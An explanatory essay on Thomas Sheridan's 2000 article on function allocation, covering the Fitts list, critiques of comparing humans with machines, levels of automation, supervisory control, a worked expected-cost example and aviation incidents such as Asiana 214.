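# Thomas B. Sheridan's "Function Allocation: Algorithm, Alchemy or Apostasy?" (2000)

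## What problem was Sheridan's paper addressing?

*Function allocation: algorithm, alchemy or apostasy?* (2000) is an article by the American engineer Thomas B. Sheridan in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. Sheridan asked whether designers of partly automatic systems can use a principled method to decide which jobs should go to people and which to machines. The three nouns in his title suggest three attitudes toward such a method. "Algorithm" suggests a procedure that would lead two competent designers, working separately, to the same division of work. "Alchemy" suggests recipes and large promises with no sound theory behind them, and "apostasy" suggests giving up the belief that such a method exists.

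Sheridan spent his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied people who indirectly control machinery such as remote manipulators and aircraft. He did much to develop the idea of supervisory control, in which a person instructs and oversees a computer that directly controls the machine. In 1978, he and William Verplank drew up a scale of levels of automation that engineers still use.

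Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which functions (tasks) of a system people perform, which machines perform, and which they share. In a car with cruise control, for example, the designers left the steering to the driver and gave control of the speed to a computer. A car with lane-keeping support divides the work differently: the driver and the car share the steering, with the car adding some turning force to the driver's.

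Price and Pulliam pointed out in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s, that a bad division of work between people and machines may limit a system permanently once it is built into hardware or software. Too much automation may leave operators unable to see what is happening or to step in usefully, while too little leaves them doing chores or tasks that people do badly. Price and Pulliam, consultants at BioTechnology, Inc., had repeatedly seen operators and pilots defeat their automation to take manual control.

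### The Fitts list

Nearly every discussion of function allocation starts from a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited at Ohio State University, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). The Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, was planning a new air traffic control system and paid for advice on the human side of it. Fitts and nine other psychologists visited control centres in the summer of 1950, wrote a first draft in ten days that August, and revised it with comments from more than twenty-five outside experts. The report is mainly a programme of research, and its famous list takes up less than a page.

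It came out of an attempt at forecasting. The authors wanted to know what role controllers and pilots would have in a system that did not yet exist, and they sketched four possibilities. Control might be fully automatic. It might be automatic with humans watching over it, or semi-automatic with humans performing certain critical functions. Or humans might keep the main responsibility and simply get much better displays and computers. To choose among these, the authors reasoned, it would help to have some general idea of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Their answer, in slightly altered wording, was this:

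| Humans surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines surpass humans in |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | reacting fast to control signals and exerting large forces evenly and accurately |
| recognising patterns in what they see or hear | doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
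| keeping very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part when it matters | reasoning deductively, which includes computation |
| reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general principle | handling highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries rested on measurement. The eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. But when experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them look at their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft. An autopilot would have been much quicker. Other statements in the chapter were, by its authors' own account, little better than informed opinion.

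People later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, trace the name to 1970. They also describe the rule that people took from a literal reading of the list, which was to automate whatever the machine does better and give the rest to the human operator.

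Fitts and his co-authors were much more careful than that. They wrote that any list of human advantages had to come with the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", and the heading of each column limits the comparison to "present-day" machines. They described their comparisons as a starting point, said that few rules existed for deciding when to build a machine for a job, and noted that cost, training, the upkeep of skills and the length of a working life also affected the decision. Their firmest advice about the division of labour concerned monitoring, which is not on the list. They argued that people make poor monitors because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive, and so as a rule machines should monitor men.

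They were still hopeful, however, because they thought that for any fixed sum of money there was probably a unique combination of human and machine elements that would give the greatest efficiency. If they were right, it is sensible to look for a method of finding that combination, and the first item in their research programme was to establish principles for making such decisions. They admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this. Sheridan examined the same ambition half a century later.

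Many readers forgot the reservations that came with the list. Sheridan wrote on the first page of the 2000 article, as quoted by de Winter and Dodou, that human factors engineers (specialists in fitting equipment to the people who use it) had taken the list "as a kind of gospel", a counterpart to "Moses' 10 commandments, or Luther's 95 theses". Fitts himself said in 1962 that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list as a scientific theory, think he was too harsh.

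### Three traditional strategies

Comparing abilities was only one way to divide the work. In 1991, the engineer William Rouse sorted the traditional approaches into three kinds, which Inagaki (2003) describes in *Adaptive Automation*.

In comparison allocation, the designer applies the Fitts list, assigning each function to a human or a machine depending on which performs it better. In leftover allocation, the designer automates everything possible and leaves the rest to the operators. In economic allocation, the designer gives a function to a person if automating it would cost more than hiring somebody, even if a suitable machine exists.

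The three strategies can easily lead to different allocations. Suppose the function is steering a delivery van. A designer who compares abilities checks whether the computer or the driver steers better on the roads the van will use. Under the leftover strategy, the designer gives steering to the computer as soon as any computer can do it. Under the economic strategy, the designer compares the computer's price with the driver's wages. The scheme has no rule for ranking these considerations, so the designer has to choose among values before calculating anything.

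Each strategy also has its own problems. Leftover and economic allocation take no account of what people are like. Operators may be left with unrelated tasks and no assurance of a satisfying job, and may be unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a given function. Comparison allocation does consider the human, but critics whom Inagaki cites found the Fitts list too general and not quantitative. The comparison can also change, because an operator who outperforms the machine early in a shift may not do so when tired or under time pressure.

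All of these strategies produce a static allocation, a division fixed at design time. Inagaki shows why this is awkward using two functions of an airliner, lateral steering and altitude control. Pilots usually do both during take-off. In the climb, they may keep the steering and let the automation control altitude. In the cruise they often hand over both, and during the descent they may take one back. If the designer had to assign each function permanently, the only options would be to automate neither function, both, only the steering, or only the altitude control, and none of these is practical.

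### Dissatisfaction in the 1980s and 1990s

By the early 1980s, the technique was thirty years old, and people who looked for successful uses of it found very few. This suggests that these problems weren't just a result of the technique being new.

Price and Pulliam's firm studied function allocation twice. For the US Department of Defense, it reviewed the research literature and the histories of recent weapons and equipment purchases. The department's regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design cycle, but the firm could not find a single case in which anyone had done so systematically across a whole system. Then, with support from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it reviewed the methods that researchers had proposed since Fitts, including longer lists, procedural guides and computer simulations. Most had either never reached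 a usable form or assumed large bodies of reference data that did not exist. Price and Pulliam wrote that there appeared to be "no instance of a proven methodology". The existing methods helped mainly with manual and visual tasks, whereas the work in a nuclear control room is largely thinking.

The firm went on to devise a careful procedure for control rooms, but its rules did not settle every case. The design team first identifies the functions that must be automated, for example because a regulation requires it, because the place is too dangerous for people, or because no human could react in time. Next it identifies those that must stay with people, such as developing strategies, detecting patterns and deciding what an event means. It takes these two steps for the whole system, then for the subsystems, then for their parts. Normally, a substantial share of the functions remains that either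 a person or a machine could reasonably handle. The team sorts these by type and assigns each to whichever seems the best choice, considering cost and feasibility. It then checks whether people can do the work assigned to them and whether an operator would find the job coherent and acceptable. If not, the team repeats the process.

So the procedure is most definite about the obvious cases. For contested cases, it supplies decision aids and some data on human performance, but Price and Pulliam wrote that "the actual decisions remain judgmental". Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) presented the full method to the regulator in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control*. They called the allocation of control functions "an intractable problem" that grows more severe as systems become more complex, and they did not expect to have solved it. They claimed only that a design team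 using the method would consider the question in an orderly way.

A NATO research group came to much the same view from a wider survey. Between 1988 and 1991 it reviewed the human engineering techniques used in different nations and concluded that function allocation was the weakest class of technique available. Part of the reason, Beevis and Essens (1997) explain in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, was that most of the techniques used only an ordinal scale, which ranked man above machine or machine above man without measuring the difference. Designers could therefore use few of the analyses to estimate how much faster or safer the whole system would become if a task were reassigned.

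The group then held a workshop on improving matters. Its participants agreed that design teams need function allocation, but they had no new technique to discuss and judged that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades. Their main practical advice, close to what Price and Pulliam had recommended, was to test allocation decisions as early as possible with simulations and prototypes. In effect, both groups told designers to make an informed guess and test it, which is respectable engineering but falls far short of a method for deriving the allocation.

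People kept using the Fitts list despite this. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

Robert Fuld made the bluntest attack in 1993, in the first issue of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. Drawing on his own experience, he called function allocation a fiction and a frustrating approach to practical design. Three years later, Hancock and Scallen (1996) took up his challenge in *The Future of Function Allocation*. They were unsurprised by Fuld's criticisms but worried that nobody had answered them. They observed that if silence meant assent, the profession agreed with Fuld, even though many of its leading textbooks still recommended the method he had dismissed. They conceded a good deal to him, arguing that the allocation problem is "chronically underspecified" because designers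 never know enough about the situation to describe every task in the terms of the Fitts list and allocate the tasks accordingly.

### The 1997 debate and the Galway conference

At the 1997 annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan organised and chaired a debate on the motion that allocating functions between humans and machines "can never be done on a rational basis". *Can the Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever Be Done …* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises the debate. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it. Harold Price, the co-chair, and Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote the 1951 report with nine others, commented at the end. Price and Van Cott had together written a review of allocation methods for the nuclear regulator.

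The motion went further than the evidence of the preceding fifteen years. The nuclear and NATO reviews had found that no proven method existed. That does not show that a method is impossible, let alone that every allocation is irrational, since a designer can have good reasons for a choice without a formula that dictates it. Whether the motion holds therefore depends largely on how strictly "rational" is defined.

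Shortly after the debate, Sheridan gave a plenary paper at the First International Conference on Allocation of Functions, which the National University of Ireland hosted in Galway from 1 to 3 October 1997. Beevis and Essens presented their account of the NATO work there. The plenary and the 2000 article belong to the same discussion, but we can't assume they are the same text, because more than two years separate them and the 1998 summary includes only a few points from the talk.

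The journal's special issue on function allocation followed in February 2000. *Dialogues on function allocation*, by McCarthy, Fallon and Bannon, appears immediately before Sheridan's article. It starts from the poet Seamus Heaney's discomfort with "either-or" claims about the place where he grew up, which was both industrial and agricultural. Fuld's article appears immediately after Sheridan's and returns to his claim of seven years earlier that function allocation is a fiction. He had softened a little, and now wrote that function allocation "is a useful theory but not a practical method".

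## Why did Sheridan doubt that a formula could divide the work?

What follows draws on Sheridan's other writings, chiefly his book *Humans and Automation* (2002), and on authors who cite the 2000 article.

Sheridan remarked that engineers had treated the Fitts list like the Ten Commandments. This may explain the word "apostasy" in his title, since an engineer who stopped trusting the list would be an apostate. Commandments apply everywhere, but whether a person or a machine is the better choice depends on the job, the equipment and even the time of day. Sheridan's most practical objection starts from this fact.

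### The missing data

Anyone who wants to use the Fitts list, Sheridan wrote in the 2002 book, "needs data that are context dependent, but these data are mostly unavailable". Inagaki quotes the sentence. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assign a function by comparing abilities, a designer has to know how well a person and a machine would each perform it in the new system.
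2. Performance depends on context, so figures from other systems are a poor substitute.
3. For most functions, nobody has figures for the right context.
4. So in most cases the designer cannot make the comparison.

Suppose a designer has to decide whether an operator or a computer program should diagnose a faulty pump in a chemical works. The sensible choice depends on how often each would get the diagnosis right. The operator would be using displays that do not exist yet, perhaps at night with other alarms sounding, and nobody has written the program. A designer who followed the 1951 list would choose the operator, because diagnosis takes judgement and inductive reasoning. But the list compares people in general with the machines of 1951, so it does not show how often this plant's operators or the new program would be right.

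The context also includes how the other functions are allocated. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes a pilot who flies with the control column while an automatic throttle manages the engines. The two functions have separate performers, but when the throttle changes the aircraft's speed, the pitch changes too, and the pilot has to compensate. A test of each function alone would miss this extra work. With ten functions and two possible performers for each, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible allocations, and in principle any of them could contain such an interaction.

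Timing adds to the problem, because designers have to allocate functions before they can get the most relevant data, which come from people working with the finished system. Feigh and Pritchett call function allocation the earliest possible design decision from a human factors perspective, because training, procedures and interfaces all follow from it. In *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, Kovesdi (2022) draws several criticisms from Sheridan's book, including a similar one that a designer needs to know the context beforehand to assign a function responsibly.

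Measurements of machines also go out of date. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan called the Fitts list "well out of date" because sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of the items Fitts gave to humans. Even a designer with complete figures for people and machines would have to keep updating the machine figures.

The strength of this argument depends on why the data are missing. If researchers just haven't collected them yet, then a formula is mainly a matter of time and money. But in 1985 Harold Price thought the data would probably never exist. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role …*, a literature review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, write that designers still need human performance data to make their initial allocations.

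The same review describes a possible remedy. Researchers have built simplified control-room simulators, such as Rancor, in which large numbers of non-experts can try out different allocations cheaply. A companion computer model, HUNTER, quickly simulates large volumes of human performance data. These tools could well weaken the third premise for routine work. I expect them to help less with the contested functions, because non-experts can use the simulators only if these concentrate on tasks that follow practised skills or set rules, which don't include working out what an unfamiliar event means.

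### Describing people in machine terms

Feigh and Pritchett cite Sheridan's 2000 article for a different criticism, that lists like the Fitts list describe human abilities in machine terms. The list's human column includes detecting small amounts of light and sound, and storing and recalling information, and much the same words could specify a sensor and a memory unit.

A comparison of speed and storage leaves out responsibility, among other things, according to Feigh and Pritchett. A designer can give a machine the authority to carry out a function, but unless the machine has proved safe in all foreseeable conditions, some person remains accountable for the result. The machine has no sense of obligation and feels no embarrassment at failing. It stops working properly outside the conditions it was built for, whereas a human colleague will generally keep trying to do the job.

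Nehemiah Jordan had made this argument much more forcefully in 1963, and Sheridan took up his ideas. Jordan started from a complaint by two experienced observers, Swain and Wohl, that there was no adequate systematic method for allocating functions and that ten years of research since Fitts had brought the field no closer to one. He blamed the failure of so much competent work on the practice of comparing people with machines.

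Jordan's first premise is that to compare a person with a machine, an engineer must describe what both do in the same terms, which in practice means the machine's terms. His second is that once somebody has described a task exactly in those terms, it is generally possible to build a machine that performs it better. The comparison will therefore always tend to favour the machine. To the extent that a man is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". A designer who applies the comparison consistently will end up designing people out of the system.

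Fitts had noticed the same thing a year earlier but drew a different conclusion. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, which engineers could presumably use to build a device that did as well or better. If no such device was possible, he thought, this only showed how much psychologists still had to learn.

De Winter and Dodou think the paradox is fallacious. Fitts and his colleagues credited people with improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, which nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, and the foreword to their report warned against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour. This fairly answers the charge that they saw people as machines. It is less useful as a defence of their method, because it relies on what machines could not do in 1951. The report stated that nobody had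 built a machine that reasons inductively, but de Winter and Dodou themselves point out that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers.

I think the first premise of Jordan's argument is weaker. A hospital can compare a doctor with a computer program by counting their wrong diagnoses, without explaining how either reaches a conclusion, so the comparison doesn't require a mechanical description of the doctor. But the results must come from the right hospital, with the right patients and equipment, so answering Jordan this way still leaves Sheridan's problem of missing data.

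### Keeping the facts, dropping the comparison

Jordan wrote that the facts in every existing version of the Fitts list were "all correct". Sheridan adopted Jordan's view in the 2002 book, writing that "the idea of comparing the human with the machine should be thrown out" but that designers should keep the facts about what each does best. He added that the main reason for keeping them was that people and machines are complementary.

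The reasoning is that people and machines have different strengths and many jobs need both at once, so the designer should ask how each can support the other rather than which should have the job. Kovesdi, summarising Sheridan, calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. In a piece for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan called it "silly" to treat automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, and gave the rivalry between astronauts and robots in space as an example. He wrote that some combination of the two is better than either alone.

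One way to make sense of this position is to treat the entries on the Fitts list as hints about where people and machines will each need help. Otherwise the position can look inconsistent, because every entry is a comparison and it isn't obvious what remains once the comparing stops. Jordan summarized the list by saying that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. A designer who reads this as a guide to mutual support will ask how the machine could catch the operator's lapses, and how the operator could step in when a situation arises that the machine wasn't designed for. Reading it as a ranking would lead the designer to automate the routine tasks and leave the rest to the operator.

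Inagaki's examples of shared control show what the second designer might build. Power steering extends what a driver can do. On some aircraft, the pilot can instead help the autopilot, adding force through the controls if they find its manoeuvre unsatisfactory. In both cases the person and the machine perform one function at the same time, so it matters little which of them would do it better alone.

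De Winter and Dodou object that theories of complementarity are useful for showing what a designer should consider, but give no explicit answer about whether to automate a particular function. Such theories are also hard to test, because nobody can check how well they fit the data or say what would prove them wrong. De Winter and Dodou cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that people who abandon a concrete interest in function allocation cannot expect to engage with engineers. Sheridan himself accepted part of this criticism in 2004, pointing out that nobody had yet worked out a useful definition of human–machine cooperation.

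I think the objection weakens complementarity as a replacement more than it weakens the case against comparison. A question can be badly posed even if no better question gives such definite answers. But designers still have to make specific decisions. The engineers of a lane-keeping system must decide how hard it turns the wheel, and they can't work that out from knowing that the driver and the car are complementary.

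### One answer for a whole flight

A further argument comes from Inagaki and William Rouse. Rouse's frustration with the Fitts list led him to ask why a function should belong to only one performer. Whether the human or the machine performs better depends on fatigue, time pressure and circumstances, so any static allocation will be wrong some of the time.

The table sets the four static allocations for Inagaki's airliner against the pattern he describes for a typical flight.

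| Phase | Who steers | Who controls altitude | Static allocation that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | pilots | pilots | automate neither |
| Climb | pilots | automation | automate altitude control only |
| Cruise | automation | automation | automate both |
| Descent | pilots take back one of the two functions | automation keeps the other | automate steering only, or altitude control only |

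Each of the four allocations suits only part of a flight. A designer who compared pilots and automation during the cruise would reach a different answer from one who compared them at take-off, and both could be right. If the allocation can change at each of the four phases, there are 4⁴, or 256, possible schedules, and only four of them keep the same allocation throughout.

Events can also force people to take over a task when no comparison of abilities would recommend it. In another of Inagaki's cases, a crew has programmed the computer for an automatic landing, but a controller tells them to land from the opposite direction because of strong winds. That runway has no equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure.

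All this counts only against formulas that give a fixed division of work. A formula could instead take the phase of flight or the pilot's workload as an input and divide the work differently at different times, as in adaptive allocation. But such a formula needs performance data for every condition in which it might act, which makes the shortage of data worse.

### Defending the list as a theory

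De Winter and Dodou's main defence of the list treats it as a scientific theory, meant to explain or predict the allocations that people have already made rather than to guide engineering decisions. This defence does not address the designer's problem. They judge the list against six criteria from cognitive science: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability.

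De Winter and Dodou argue that the list is plausible because it captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine surpasses the human. The list omits job satisfaction, cost, fatigue, changes in who performs a function during operation and much else, but they think it is wrong to expect any scientific model to include everything. More detailed models tend to apply to fewer situations. For example, a model by Wu and colleagues estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and the estimate is used to set how long messages from the car's systems are delayed. The estimate is precise, but de Winter and Dodou doubt that it would be valid outside the laboratory.

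The list is arguably adequate as an explanation because its eleven statements do not contradict each other and rest on what psychologists knew about human limits. It is also clearly interpretable and simple, and Sheridan himself wrote in 2004 that no other allocation model had replaced it in those respects.

Descriptive adequacy matters more because it concerns evidence. In existing systems, computers usually gather the data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose, plan and decide, which roughly matches the list. But the leftover strategy would produce nearly the same pattern. If designers automate whatever they can, routine work goes to the machines first and people keep the diagnosis and planning. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that anyone compared abilities, or that such a comparison explains the result.

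Generalisability is the hardest criterion for the list to meet. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou accepted that computers had come to surpass people, in some circumstances, at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, and that some of the eleven statements might no longer fully hold. They still saw perceiving patterns, inductive reasoning and improvisation as the operator's part in highly automated systems. Dickerson and colleagues write that newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, in some cases rival or exceed human performance at tasks once considered uniquely human. A defender could keep the rule "automate what the machine does better" and update the two columns, but could not use it to predict anything without filling in the columns for the case at hand. That requires the data that Sheridan complained were missing.

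The defence directly addresses two of the complaints, that the list describes people in machine terms and that complementarity should replace comparison. Its only reply to the complaint about the changing performer is that no model can include everything. That may excuse a theory, but a designer still has to decide who controls the altitude in the climb, and the defence doesn't supply the missing data. Fuld made the same distinction in 2000 when he called function allocation a useful theory but not a practical method. De Winter and Dodou quote him and reply that developing theories is the purpose of science. That may be true, but Sheridan was asking about design, and two engineers who both accept the theory could still divide the work of a new control room differently.

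## What did Sheridan recommend instead?

The 2000 article offered no new formula to replace the Fitts list. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, summarised it as seven problems of function allocation, most of them warnings. One problem is that computers offer ever greater capability, but the resulting systems are more complex and their designers more bewildered. Another is that automation looks most promising at intermediate complexity, but nobody has defined where "intermediate" begins and ends.

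Three of the seven items come closer to advice. One is that function allocation "IS design, and therefore extends beyond science". Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, take a similar point from the article's example of a bridge builder, who has to start with subjective intuitions before using objective tools. Another is that people will probably have to let machines show what they can do, then accept or resist them as the evidence becomes clear. The third is that the right allocation differs between the stages of a process: acquiring information, processing and displaying it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out.

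Sheridan worked out the more specific tools in other publications, before and after the article.

### The operator as supervisor

When a system is automated, people are still there, but their work changes from hands-on control to what Sheridan called supervisory control. According to Sheridan and Nadler, the root mistake is to think that automation simply replaces people, so that fewer people will mean fewer errors.

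In *Automation*, his short piece for the HFES, Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. On an airliner, the pilots plan a route, program it into the flight computer and monitor the instruments while the autopilot flies. If something goes wrong, they diagnose the problem and, if necessary, intervene by changing the program or taking the controls. Afterwards they learn from what happened, which should improve the next plan.

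These functions can compete for the same person's attention. In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost its rightmost engine near California, at the end of a tiring flight from Taipei, and began to roll to the right. The autopilot compensated by commanding a roll to the left. The pilot was diagnosing the engine problem with his hands off the controls when he needed to be monitoring the autopilot, so he missed the few signs of how much it was compensating: a turned control wheel, a sideslip and a loss of speed. The aircraft then pitched down and its right wing dropped. The pilot switched to manual control, recovered at 9,500 feet and landed safely.

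Sheridan admitted that even with this breakdown, the proper human role in each context is difficult to understand. He didn't expect a single model to cover all six functions, and compared building one to modelling "management". So the idea of supervisory control helps a designer see what work automation leaves for people, but it doesn't determine how much to automate.

### How much automation, and at which stage?

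Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation give designers a way to describe the options between fully manual and fully automatic. In its common form, the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
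6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

The exact number of steps isn't important. Sheridan used eight in the 2006 report and nine in a 2014 essay.

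The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority, because if the operator does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Inagaki gives the example of a combat aircraft with automatic ground collision avoidance, which operates at level 6. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and avoids the ground.

A single level is still too crude for most tasks. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and proposed that designers choose a level for each. Inagaki illustrates them with equipment on airliners:

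- **Acquiring information.** Sensors may detect an engine fire during take-off, but the system can hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet.
- **Analysing information.** The navigation display can draw an arc showing where the aircraft will start to descend.
- **Deciding.** If the collision avoidance system predicts a collision with another aircraft, it selects a manoeuvre and tells the pilots, for example, to climb.
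- **Acting.** The same system cannot move the aircraft, so the pilots have to start the manoeuvre, and they are supposed to do so within five seconds. They may ignore the instruction if they are sure that it is wrong.

In collision avoidance, the machine detects the danger and recommends a response, and a person judges the recommendation and flies the aircraft. Designers therefore need to ask how much to automate at each stage, rather than whether to give the whole task to a human or a machine. With ten levels of automation at each of four stages, they have 10,000 combinations to consider instead of two. The scheme describes the options much better than the old question did, but it doesn't provide a way to choose among them.

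People still have to make that choice by judgement or by testing. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's account of a US National Research Council committee that considered new air traffic control systems. "After much debate", the committee decided that acquiring and analysing information could and should be highly automated, as radar and weather information already were. Human controllers should make the decisions, with help from certain decision aids. Pilots would still carry out those decisions, passing much of this work to the autopilot.

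The best level can also depend on what the designer wants to improve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure for a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload, and designers could not determine from the simulation which of these mattered more.

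### Sharing and trading control

A level describes how much the computer does, but people and computers can also divide control differently over time. Sheridan distinguished sharing control, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both steer, from trading control, in which one takes over from the other. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) give an example of trading in which the operator of a Patriot air defence system switches it from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile.

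For sharing, Sheridan mainly asked which tasks to give to the person and which to the computer. This is the original allocation problem within a smaller part of the system. For trading, he asked when to hand control to the computer and when to take it back.

The second question can be just as hard. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot's automatic mode successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operators monitored it. But the system also misclassified radar tracks, which led to what they call an unacceptable number of engagements with friendly forces. An operator who has traded control to the system must notice such an error and act before the missile reaches its target. Boards of inquiry after the 2003 war criticised the crews' training for emphasising rote drills over judgement.

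### Human-centred automation

One possible answer to these questions is "human-centred automation", which roughly means putting the operator first. In *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) called the idea fashionable but wrote that its precise meaning "is not well or commonly understood". By Sheridan and Nadler's account, the 2000 article similarly called "human-centered design" an appealing slogan with inconsistent definitions.

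On one reading, the human should monitor the automation, supervise it and step in when it fails. Sheridan objected in 1995 that people may not perform well in this role, as the 1951 report had warned.

On another reading, the human should always have final authority. Inagaki points out that this principle rules out level 6 and above. He cites William Rouse's objection that people most need help when they have little attention to spare for asking, so the computer may sometimes have to step in unasked. The ground collision system strongly supports Rouse's view, since a pilot who has blacked out cannot exercise authority.

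Sheridan's 2002 book considered both automation overriding people and people overriding automation. In *Humans and Automation*, a review of the book, Andrew (2003) mentions aircraft that prevent their pilots from putting them into certain dangerous positions. People may need to take over when the automation malfunctions, or when the system can't meet all its goals and somebody has to decide which matter most.

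### Calculating who should detect a failure

Sheridan did think a formula could help with some choices. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) gave a criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect a failure. The designer needs to know how often each misses real failures, how often each raises false alarms, how likely a failure is, and the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones. The method weights these benefits and losses by their probabilities and compares the totals, known as expected values.

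A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that a missed failure costs 1,000, a false alarm costs 10 and correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that a failure is present at any given check, the expected cost of a check is:

cost = *p* × miss rate × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × 10

Suppose also that the human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks without one, while the machine misses only 2% but has a false-alarm rate of 15%. When *p* is 0.01, the costs are:

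- human: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 10 = 1.20
- machine: 0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.69

So the human has the lower cost. If *p* is 0.02, the human's cost is 2.20 and the machine's is 1.87, so the designer should choose the machine. The choice changes at a failure probability of about 1.6%. Above that, the savings from the machine's fewer misses exceed the cost of its extra false alarms.

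The calculation's answer is only as reliable as its inputs. A hundred past checks would contain about one failure in the first case and two in the second, far too few to tell the cases apart. The costs matter just as much. If a missed failure cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, the machine would be the better choice even at a 1% failure rate.

The same figures can be used to check Sheridan's claim that some combination of people and machines is better than either alone. The table adds two ways of using both, assuming that their errors are independent and that having both costs nothing extra.

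| Arrangement | Cost when *p* = 0.01 | Cost when *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Machine alone | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| Both, with an alarm if either detects a failure | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Both, with an alarm only if they agree | 1.21 | 2.39 |

At 2%, the cheapest arrangement is to sound the alarm when either the human or the machine detects a failure. A designer who considered only the human alone or the machine alone would have missed this option. At 1%, however, the human alone is the cheapest of the four arrangements, so combining the two is not always an improvement.

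This method is in some tension with Sheridan's 2002 remark that designers should throw out the idea of comparing humans with machines. The two are compatible if he was objecting to general comparisons like those in the Fitts list. Comparing one operator with one detector, using measured error rates, is much narrower, but it needs the kind of context-dependent data that he said were mostly unavailable.

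### Asiana 214 and responsibility

In his 2014 essay *Automation as alien*, Sheridan wrote that operators may not know what their automation is doing, a problem that people would not find even with an up-to-date Fitts list. His example was Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013.

The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, the automation began a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and an attempt to abort the landing at 100 feet failed. The landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall.

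Sheridan wrote that better training in the throttle's modes was one remedy, but he also asked whether some automation is too complex for busy operators to understand and use with confidence. Switching the automation off is not an easy solution either, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than the designers expect.

Sheridan thought research pointed to some intermediate level of automation as best. But this leaves open who is responsible when, for example, the software encounters a situation its designers had not quite foreseen and the operators slightly misunderstand what it is doing. He concluded that developers need a policy with "clear guidelines allocating authority and responsibility", but did not draft one in the essay.

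### The dispute over levels

The levels of automation have drawn much criticism, some of it on this point. In the opening paper of a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, David Kaber defended the levels but acknowledged problems with them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he noted, including that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". At level 6, for instance, the operator can veto an action, but the scale doesn't specify who is to blame if the operator has too little time to judge it.

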